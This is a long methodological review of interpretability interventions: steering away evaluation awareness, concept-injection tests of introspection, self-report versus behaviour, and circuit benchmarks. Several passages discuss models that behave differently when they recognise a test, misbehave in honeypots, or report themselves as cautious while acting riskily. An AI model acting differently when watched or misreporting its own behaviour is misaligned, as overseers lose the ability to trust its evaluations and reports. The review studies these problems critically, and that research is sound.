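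Opposite effects like these can cancel. Suppose a model complies with 60% of requests when it mentions no test, 80% when it says the test is about ability, and 40% when it says the test is about safety. If the two kinds of remark are equally common, deleting both leaves the average at 60%. A researcher would find no effect, although each remark had changed the chance of compliance by 20 percentage points.

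Simple correlations can also exaggerate the effect of remarks about being tested. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, QwQ mentioned a test in 108 of 1,320 responses to potentially harmful questions and refused in about 94% of those 108. It refused 56.5% of the time on the fixed set of questions where it mentioned no test, a gap of about 37 points. But the part of the effect they attribute to missing text works out to only about 3 to 6 points within the 108 responses. Most of the gap probably exists because the questions that make QwQ suspect a test are ones it would refuse anyway.

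### Are matched controls enough?

Anthropic has other evidence for its steering results besides the random features. None of the prompt pairs mentions good or bad behaviour, and the text that activates the chosen features doesn't suggest that they represent ethics. The vectors also came from several sources, so they are unlikely to share the same accidental side effect. Anthropic acknowledges that some vectors might combine awareness with alignment, but considers this less likely for these reasons. The method also gave the right answer on the type-hint organism.

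A company deciding whether to release a model may not need to know exactly how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. If the model still behaves better than its predecessor when steered with several vectors that plausibly suppress this awareness, that is reassuring even if steering itself causes some of the remaining misbehaviour.

The neuron study is strong evidence against relying on matched controls or on the meaning of the examples. Feng and colleagues compared the selected neurons with random ones matched in number and layer. The random neurons barely changed refusal, but about half of the selected neurons' effect went through the refusal direction, even though only 3 of the 147 sentences used to find them explicitly mentioned refusing. The model itself may connect recognising a test with refusing, in which case vectors from many different sources could all share that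 connection. Matching random vectors by how much they disturb the model, instead of by length, wouldn't help, because a random vector of any strength contains almost none of the refusal direction.

The practical argument is also weaker than it looks. Low misbehaviour under steering is reassuring only if the vector removed most of the model's recognition that it was being evaluated, and Donnelly and colleagues' vector removed as little as 9% of it. Steering could also make the model more cautious as a side effect, which would hide an increase in misbehaviour. The steered model might also detect the interference with its activations and respond to that.

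For Sonnet 4.5, the results with random features make general damage an unlikely explanation for the misbehaviour on honeypots. They don't show how much of it came from the model failing to recognise the tests and how much from weaker refusal or less deliberation. Nor can the 8–9% be read as the rate of misbehaviour in deployment. Even if a vector removed recognition perfectly, the result would only describe how the model behaves in honeypots it takes for real, and real users may rarely put it in such situations.

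A more direct control would apply the same vector to similar prompts that the model doesn't recognise as tests. Suppose steering raises misbehaviour by 8 points on recognised tests and by 5 points on unrecognised ones. If its side effects are equal on both, only 3 points come from lost recognition. To run this experiment, researchers need to know which prompts the model has silently recognised. The methods that Donnelly and colleagues tested couldn't reliably identify these prompts, even in a model trained to leave a visible sign.

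## Can injected or suppressed concepts test what a model reports about itself?

Models learn from a great deal of text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce a plausible description of an internal state whether or not they are in it. Researchers therefore can't just ask a model whether it has recognised a test and trust the answer. One way to check a model's reports about itself is to put a known state into the model and see whether its answers reflect that state.

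In concept injection, researchers build a vector for a concept such as "bread", add it to the model's activations, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. The intervention is ordinary steering, but they measure what the model reports about the vector. Here "notice" and "detect" mean only that the report depends on the injection, without implying that the model experiences anything.

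### The first experiments

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025, on nine Claude models. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Lindsey injected the resulting vector from just before the question through the end of the answer. The model succeeded only if it said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

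In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the models released to the public claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is far below 20%.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria:

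- *Accuracy*: the description is true.
- *Grounding*: the description would change if the internal state changed.
- *Internality*: the model didn't work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. If we inject a vector for "love" into a model and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because the injection has made that the most likely next word. The answer is true and depends on the injection, but the model need not have represented the injection as a thought. Asking whether there is an injected thought is a better test, because the vector for "love" doesn't contain the answer "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have found the representation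 itself.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to give an out-of-place word as its reply and then asked whether the word was intentional. Models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the word's vector at positions before the forced reply, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply didn't have this effect, so the model's answer seems to depend on something it computed before the word appeared.

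Most trials fail, though. Lindsey also used only one or a few prompts per experiment, and the prompt matters a lot. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the set-up, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers looked like introspection.

### A push towards "yes"

An injected vector could make a model seem to detect it just by making the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers.

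However, counting answers can miss such a bias. Suppose that injection raises the logit for "yes" relative to "no" by 4 on every question. If the difference between the two logits starts at −3 on the detection question, the probability of "yes" rises from 5% to 73%. On a question about whether the Moon is made of green cheese, the difference might start at −10, and the probability would rise from 0.005% to 0.25%. Counting answers would show a large effect on the first question and none on the second, even though injection shifted both equally.

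*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) therefore compares the logits on both kinds of question at identical injection settings. In the small open models it studied, the general shift towards "yes" accounted for all of the apparent detection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reached the same conclusion about yes-or-no detection in Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models such as Opus 4.1 may not have this problem. Researchers can also avoid it by asking, for instance, which of two sentences carried the injection, because a push towards "yes" favours neither answer.

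Obvious factual questions may differ too much from the detection question to reveal a bias that depends on what is being asked about. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed detection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent responses and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model claimed detection without an injection, but Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama 50. Zero in 30 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%, so false alarms could account for the lowest detection rates.

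Plain factual questions showed little bias in these models. Then Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen questions that resembled the detection prompt:

- *Another model.* At many layers, Qwen claimed that a different model had received an injection about as often as it claimed to have received one itself.
- *False experiences.* At layer 30 and the highest strength, which they had chosen partly because claims about other models were rare there, Qwen reported the feeling of having hands in 29% of coherent responses.
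- *Absurd claims.* At the same setting, it agreed in 16.3% of coherent responses that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

Detection claims were still more common than any of these false claims at the layers with little bias, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a real effect remains there. But a good part of a high detection rate can come from the model's tendency to agree with strange suggestions about injected thoughts and new sensations, which questions about cheese wouldn't have revealed.

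*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested a more specific version of the yes-bias explanation, in which some concept vectors overlap with a single direction that promotes "yes". The test takes two concepts, A and B, and steers the model first with the vector A − B and then with B − A. These vectors have opposite overlaps with the "yes" direction, so if the explanation were right, at most one of them should trigger detection. In Gemma 3 27B, both triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts and 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones, which a single direction can't explain.

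The paper then traced a two-stage mechanism. Soon after the injection, a varied set of features responds to disturbances along many directions. These features suppress later ones that normally make the model answer "no". In a sense this is a bias towards "yes", since the disturbance removes a default "no". It is more interesting than the bias in small models because the "yes" depends on features that respond to the disturbance. The next question is how much information those features carry about what was injected.

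### Naming a concept without detecting it

Steered models tend to talk about the injected concept anyway, so naming it correctly is weak evidence by itself. Lindsey requires the model to claim detection before it names the concept, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model reads the word in its own answer and infers that something is wrong. But the vector could still make the model claim detection because that claim leads to a mention of the concept.

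To test whether a model reports an injection only because doing so lets it mention the injected concept, Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials, close to its usual rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested a similar prompt, and another that rewarded detection but penalised mentioning any concept. Detection stayed at a moderate rate with no false alarms, so a tendency to say the word explains little of the reported detection.

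Another control is to stop steering before the model answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injects a concept into an earlier part of the conversation, and the model generates no text while the vector is active. Lederman and Mahowald object that this doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from becoming more likely to say it. Attention heads can still read the altered activations at the earlier positions, so the injection may make the word more likely to appear in the answer even though no vector is added there.

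Their own version of this experiment separates the two halves of the report. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen named the concept much less often, which suggests that continued injection during the answer produces many of the correct names. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", as were 21.3% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses also tended towards common, concrete and pleasant things. A model with partial access to the content of an injection might instead guess a related word, such as "toast" for "bread".

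Lederman and Mahowald also changed naming far more than detection by putting the concept into the model's own earlier reply, so that it acknowledged the instructions with "Bread." instead of the usual "Ok." Without an injection, neither model reported a thought after this edit. With an injection, the edit raised correct naming at layer 35 in Qwen from 6.1% to 23.8%, while detection rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer. The models apparently detect that something is unusual, then guess the concept from whatever information is available.

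Results from vectors with no known meaning fit this account. Opus 4.1 detects random vectors much less readily than concept vectors. Even when random vectors were scaled to the length of a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main experiment, the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials, so a large disturbance is not always enough to be detected. But the negatives of concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, and the words the model reported detecting had no discernible pattern.

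Detecting an anomaly may still fall short of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) requires two tests to establish introspection: one that the model can't pass from the input alone, and one where monitoring its own state should give a different result from simply doing the task. The paper found that models couldn't reliably tell tampering with their activations from changes to their input text, so a model that reports an injected thought may have detected something unusual without being able to tell where it came from.

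*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Lindsey injected a word while models read an unrelated sentence, and the better models could both copy the sentence and name the word. But he asked for each separately, so the models had to keep two kinds of information apart, which is easier than deciding whether an unexplained oddity came from the input or from interference.

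### Trained denials

Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings, and this can hide a model's ability to detect injected concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ablating the refusal direction in Gemma 3 27B made the model report injections far more often. The table compares the ablated model with the ordinary model and with the base model, which was not trained as an assistant.

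| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Claims detection after an injection | Claims detection without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model is a useful warning, because its 40% would look impressive without the last column. It doesn't discriminate at all.

The last row could reflect either a large improvement in detection or a change in the model's threshold for answering "yes". Suppose that an internal signal of disturbance varies from trial to trial along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that its average is 0 without an injection and 1.8 with one. If the model answers "yes" whenever the signal exceeds 3.05, it reports 10.6% of injections and gives false alarms in 0.1% of other trials. If the threshold drops to 1.45, the figures become 63.7% and 7.4%. These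 figures match the two rows in the table almost exactly, with no change in the signal. The ablation may therefore have revealed an ability to detect injections that the model already had, which is the paper's interpretation.

Lederman and Mahowald found more direct evidence of hidden detection. They read provisional answers from the middle layers on trials where the model's final answer was "no". In those layers, injection often raised the probability of "yes" relative to "no" to between 10 and 1,000 times its normal level, and late layers then lowered it again. Injection lowered the ratio on ordinary questions with the answer "no", so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the increase.

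Training can also improve detection. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the open model OLMo 3.1 32B claimed to detect injections more often when there were none than when there were some. A model must learn to reliably say "no" when nothing has been injected before its "yes" is informative. OLMo could first tell the two cases apart after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the pairs were shuffled, this ability almost disappeared.

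Researchers can also train models to detect injected concepts. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model detected 1.2% of injections. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) taught it to report them reliably, even when the injected vector was present at only one token position. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, reached 100% detection and 84% correct naming in another small model, but saw limited transfer to other tasks that involve monitoring or controlling internal states. A perfect score after such training shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the model would report truthfully on anything else about itself.

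Shiller's review *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of open models and tested how much rival explanations could account for, including models' tendency to deny having mental states. Shiller found the results messy and concluded that these other factors explain enough of the apparent introspection to undermine the case for it. Shiller still considers the question open, because the most plausible candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models. Outsiders can't edit those models' activations, so it is up to researchers inside the companies to show that their models really differ from the open ones. That seems right. Lindsey's false-alarm controls are good, but the questions about hands and cows came later, and comparing logits on control questions would be easy to add.

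### Suppressing "deception" and getting claims of experience

Berg and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed internal features labelled as deception and found that models claimed to have experiences more often. This attracted attention because, if suppressing those features makes a model less able to deceive, its usual denials of experience may be deceptive.

That inference holds only if the features are specific to deception, and labeling them as deception features doesn't show that they are. A feature that is active when a character lies may also be active in fiction, in role-play, or when an assistant recites a stock answer about being an AI. Suppressing it could then produce claims of experience by removing the stock answer, and those claims would be no more honest than the earlier denials. Suppression could also produce the same result by making the model more likely to agree with whatever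 the question suggested.

Evidence from related interventions makes it quite plausible that the effect extends beyond honesty. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (Keeling, 2026) reports that safety training that teaches models not to claim consciousness also made them attribute less of a mind to animals and natural objects and express less spiritual belief. Steering with a consciousness vector reversed these changes, as did ablating the refusal direction. The steered models also answered surveys on religion, moral values, hope and well-being more as people do. Their ability to reason about other people's mental states didn't decline, so general damage to the models is a poor explanation for these results.

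A vector that makes a model attribute more of a mind to both itself and natural objects has probably changed how freely the model attributes minds, rather than uncovered a private fact about the model. The model's claims about itself could still be true, but this experiment isn't evidence for them. Ablating refusal also has much the same effect as adding "consciousness", so a feature connected with refusal might produce Berg and colleagues' result even if it had nothing to do with lying.

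Researchers could use questions with known answers to test whether suppressing supposed deception features makes a model more honest. If it does, the model should stop telling lies it was trained or instructed to tell, and should still deny having hands. If claims of hands, childhood memories and experience all rise together, the suppression has mainly made the model say yes more often. Passing both checks would strengthen the case that these are deception features, but it wouldn't verify the claims of experience, because honest speakers can be wrong about themselves.

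### Moving what a model says without moving what it does

For some traits, researchers can compare a self-report with behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues did this for risk-taking in four open models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026). They applied the same vector at the same strength while a model filled in a questionnaire and, in a separate conversation, while it performed a risk-taking task. They built the vectors in nine ways and compared all of them with random directions.

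Vectors built from descriptions of personality, such as accounts of a person who likes risks, changed the questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They didn't change behaviour more than random directions did in any of 40 combinations. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the tasks changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, typically by 42 times the standard deviation of the random results, while the questionnaire answers stayed within the range that random directions produced.

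Only vectors derived from direct instructions about the task seemed to shift both the model's self-reports and its behaviour, and only weakly. Much of this effect came from wording. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for surface cues, mostly words about quantity, these vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for vectors derived from the model's own choices.

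When Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that shifts behaviour with one that shifts self-report, behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 77.4% of cases, up from 8.5%, so a model can describe itself as cautious while taking risks.

In Lindsey's terms, this is a failure of grounding, because a change inside the model transformed its choices but not its description of itself. However, a vector built from choices in two tasks may encode a habit specific to those tasks rather than a general appetite for risk, in which case the questionnaire answers needn't have changed. The trait vectors are more worrying for steering research. Someone who validated a "risk-taking" vector by asking the model how much it likes risks would have found a clear effect, but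 would have been wrong to expect the model's behavior to change.

### When the model notices the steering

Psychologists call it reactivity when measuring people changes how they behave. Steering may have the same problem. If a model detects that its activations have been altered, it may become more cautious or treat the situation as artificial, and the researcher will attribute the change to the concept in the vector. Experiments that suppress a model's awareness of being tested are especially vulnerable to this, because altered activations are themselves a clue that the model is in an experiment.

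It is hard to say how often this happens. The high detection rates come from prompts that explain the injection and ask about it. Without that explanation, Opus 4.1 gave signs of introspection in 2 of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found fewer detections and more false alarms when its prompt asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual. But the refusal experiment and the readings from the middle layers suggest that models under-report what they register, so a model that never mentions the steering may still respond to it. Noticing the steering also need not change the behaviour under study, and a detection rate doesn't show whether it did.

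Random vectors of equal length are a poor control for reactivity. Opus 4.1 detects them less often than concept vectors, so they will produce less reactivity, and subtracting their effect won't remove all of it. Vectors for unrelated concepts would be better, provided that the model detects them as often as the vector under test. Such a match should be possible, since detection rates vary widely between concepts. Gemma 3 27B detected 242 of 500 concepts at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often.

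The negative of the vector can also serve as a control, because the model may notice it about as easily as the original. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tests, and suppressing its recognition of tests raises this to 12%, while the reversed vector lowers it to 4%. As with the sycophancy vector, we can split the changes of +2 and −6 points into a part that doesn't depend on direction (−2) and a part that does (±4). If weakening and strengthening recognition have equal and opposite effects, the loss of recognition added 4 points and the disturbance subtracted 2, so comparing 12% with 10% understates the effect by half. The calculation doesn't show whether the 2-point reduction happened because the model noticed the steering or because the steering simply disrupted it.

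## How can an intervention be calibrated when the true answer is unknown?

Calibrating an instrument means testing it on something whose true value you know, such as putting a thermometer in melting ice. Nobody knows the true workings of a large language model, so researchers have to calibrate their interventions on other systems and then argue that the results also apply to the large model.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a simulated chip from an early Atari games console. Engineers fully understand the connections and functions of the chip's 3,510 transistors. The researchers removed transistors one at a time and recorded whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all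 three games. That leaves at most 385 transistors whose removal stopped only one or two games.

No transistor on the chip specialises in a game. Each one helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and a game fails if it needs that operation. A transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong can therefore look like a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording expect that such results wouldn't generalise to other games.

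The removals were as clean as an intervention can be, so better controls wouldn't have prevented the mistake of concluding that a transistor is for a particular game because the game needs it. An attention head whose removal hurts only one of three tested tasks could mislead a researcher in the same way. Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, which is a good argument for using prompts that isolate one step of a task.

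### Lesions, rescue and double dissociation

Brains also react to damage, unlike the chip. In 2015, Otchy and colleagues reported that temporarily silencing a brain area disrupted skills that survived, or soon returned, after permanent removal of the same area. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains a case in songbirds. Silencing one area disturbed activity in a downstream area, and this disturbance caused the deficit. The behaviour recovered once the downstream area adjusted.

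Permanent removal can mislead in the opposite direction. *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, describes two brain areas that can each trigger eye movements. Animals that permanently lose one have only a temporary deficit, but animals that lose both have a lasting one. Recovery therefore doesn't show that the missing area had no role, just as GPT-2 small's good performance without its name movers doesn't show that they do nothing.

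Editing activations during a run is more like temporary silencing than permanent removal, because the weights don't adjust. A researcher could imitate permanent removal by ablating a component and continuing to train the model without it. If an ability lost to the ablation returned after very little training, the ablation might mainly have disturbed later layers, or the model might have relearned the ability in another way.

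*A robust role for motor cortex* describes how older surgical methods could destroy not only the targeted area but also nerve fibres passing through it. Researchers developed toxins that kill the cell bodies in an area and spare those fibres. Ablating a direction in the residual stream resembles the surgery, because it also removes what earlier layers wrote along that direction for later layers to use. Ablating only what one layer writes along that direction is closer to using the toxin.

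Geneticists use *rescue experiments* to check for off-target effects. They can silence a gene with a short piece of RNA that matches its sequence, but the RNA may also silence other genes with similar sequences. If the treated cell develops a defect, they add a version of the gene that makes the same protein but whose sequence differs enough to escape the RNA. If the cell recovers, the loss of that protein caused the defect, because any other silenced genes are still silent.

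The obvious way to copy this in a language model doesn't work. If we subtract a steering vector and then add it back, we get

$$(h - \alpha v) + \alpha v = h,$$

which undoes the side effects along with the intended effect. A real rescue has to restore the concept by a separate route. For example, a researcher who has suppressed a model's recognition of tests could state in the prompt that it is being tested. If misbehaviour falls back to its original level, lost recognition becomes a more plausible cause of the rise. The analogy fails at this point, though, because a geneticist knows that both versions of the gene make the same protein, while nobody can check that the prompt restores exactly what the vector removed. The statement might also make the model more cautious in general, so the researcher would have to test its effect without steering too.

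If brain damage impairs one task and not another, the first task may simply be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which damage to area A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to area B impairs task 2 but not task 1. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results. The equivalent for steering would be one vector that makes the model recognise tests less often without affecting refusal, and another that makes it refuse less often without affecting recognition. This would be good evidence against general damage. But two transistors that each stop a different game also form a perfect double dissociation, even though neither is specialised for a game.

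### Networks with known circuits

Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues, compiles a short program, such as one that reverses a sequence, directly into the weights of a transformer. The researcher therefore knows which components carry out each step. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that these transformers are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features overlap.

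*InterpBench* is a collection of 86 small transformers that keep the known circuits but have more natural weights. Of these, 85 are based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of a program to a component of a new network, then trained the network with three goals:

- It must give the right answers.
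- When they replace a component's activation with one from another input, the output must change exactly as the program's output would if the corresponding step had that other value.
- When they do the same to a component outside the circuit, the output must stay the same.

The last goal is an addition to an earlier method. Without it, networks gave the right answers, but components outside the intended circuit still influenced the output.

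They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by its AUROC for telling connections in the true circuit from the others.

| Method | How it chooses the circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Patches connections one at a time and drops those with little effect | Joint best |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates the effect of every connection from gradients | Poor |
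| EAP with integrated gradients | Averages the gradients at several points between two inputs | No significant difference from ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | Learns by gradient descent which connections to keep | Close third |
| Subnetwork probing, by component | Learns by gradient descent which components to keep | Clearly worse than ACDC |

A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score for component-level probing about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, hadn't shown a clear difference between the two methods.

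Some of this ranking may be a product of the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores, and this would handicap methods that rely on gradients. The "known" circuits also depend on the type of ablation. With mean ablation, only components in the circuit had an effect, but with zero ablation some others did too, because the training allows components outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes.

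Newer benchmarks still lack a known true answer for real transformers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds more programs to *InterpBench* and holds out 16 cases to test whether a method works on circuits it has not seen. The paper says that no established method is known for getting provably correct circuits for real transformers.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues (2025) mainly uses ordinary trained models and measures faithfulness instead. According to *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), it has two scores: the area under the curve of faithfulness across circuit sizes, and the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness. Suppose a method's circuits recover 60%, 90% and 120% of the full model's performance at three sizes. The average is 90%, but the average distance from 100% is about 23 points, so overshooting improves the first score but worsens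 the second. EAP with integrated gradients has the best average performance on this benchmark, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. It also did well on *InterpBench*, which is somewhat reassuring, but a high faithfulness score can't show that a circuit is the true one.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights offers a simpler test. It hasn't learned anything, so a method that finds a learned mechanism in it is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights, where a probe could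 predict to some extent whether a film review was positive. This is unsurprising, because different words still produce different activations when the weights are random.

Correcting for the number of comparisons is not enough, because a probe's accuracy can be far above chance and still no higher than on a random network. Researchers should therefore compare the probe's accuracy with that random-network baseline. The flexible alignment searches that Sutter and colleagues ran on random networks would also have failed this comparison.

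In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders, which supply many of the features that researchers use for steering. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then wrote a description of each feature, such as "mentions of rivers", and tried to use the description to judge whether examples of the feature were marked correctly. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random models as for trained ones. When each token instead had a new random representation every time it appeared, the descriptions worked little better than chance.

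Features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A feature that is active whenever the word "river" appears is easy to describe, but it can exist in a network that has learned nothing. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. So the autoencoders did find something different in trained models, which the usual score didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues say their results don't show that autoencoders fail to find learned features.

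Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, have stronger evidence against the autoencoders themselves. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and tested how many the autoencoders could recover. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders recovered mainly the most common features, so they would be most likely to miss a feature for something rare, such as planning to deceive.

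They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for precise editing of the model's knowledge, while ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. One version forced each feature direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but such a direction can still have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned. Even so, success at editing is weak evidence that an autoencoder's features are the ones the model uses.

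Random networks are less useful for testing steering or unlearning, because they have no refusals to weaken or facts to remove. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons, including partly trained models and models with only one block randomised. A researcher can use a partly trained model to check whether an effect depends on something learned late in training.

### Formal tests of a proposed circuit

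Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- *Independence*: after the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance on the same prompts.
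- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

They calibrated the tests on two compiled circuits, then applied them to four that researchers had found in trained transformers. Three of these are the induction circuit, which continues repeated text; the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in code documentation; and the greater-than circuit, which completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

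| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (small transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (small transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Equivalence is a very strict standard. A circuit that did slightly worse than the full model on every prompt would fail. The two GPT-2 circuits were also more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But many of their connections are unnecessary, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

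Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no significant violation, which could also happen if it used too few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real violation.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one circuit may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and each version has different intermediate steps.

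They found 85 different circuits in this network that gave the right answer every time. Each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where patching gave exactly the results each algorithm predicted. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore wasn't enough to determine which algorithm the network used, even with no noise and no limit on the search.

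When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, so large models that do many things may have fewer interpretations than this growth suggests. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

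*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* looked for signs of the problem in GPT-2 small and two Llama models of about a billion parameters. It resampled the original prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit with each sample. It measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 connections each means sharing about 72. The paper tentatively proposes 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

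Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On the greater-than task in one Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). Yet the circuits were almost equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts.

Circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the prompt, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. Circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of their performance.

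This null result is convincing because the paper included a positive control. It trained small transformers to use two different rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and showed that its method detected the difference. During evaluation, keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

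So a researcher who finds a different circuit after changing the prompts shouldn't conclude that the model has switched mechanisms. But the agreement in the Pythia models doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the "exclusive or" network, where the competing explanations describe different algorithms. A claim that a model uses a particular algorithm needs evidence that would have been different if the model used one of the others.

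### From a known system to a frontier model

The networks in *InterpBench* are very small and perform one task each. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that can't find the right circuit there won't find it in a leading model. This inference is not fully reliable, because unusually small gradients may have caused some of the failures on the benchmark.

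Success on *InterpBench* is even harder to transfer to other models. Its networks are trained so that replacing a component's activation changes the output exactly as the program predicts, which penalises any later component that compensates for the change. In GPT-2 small, that kind of compensation, called self-repair, hid most of the effect of removing the name movers. A method could therefore pass on *InterpBench* without being tested against self-repair or thousands of overlapping features.

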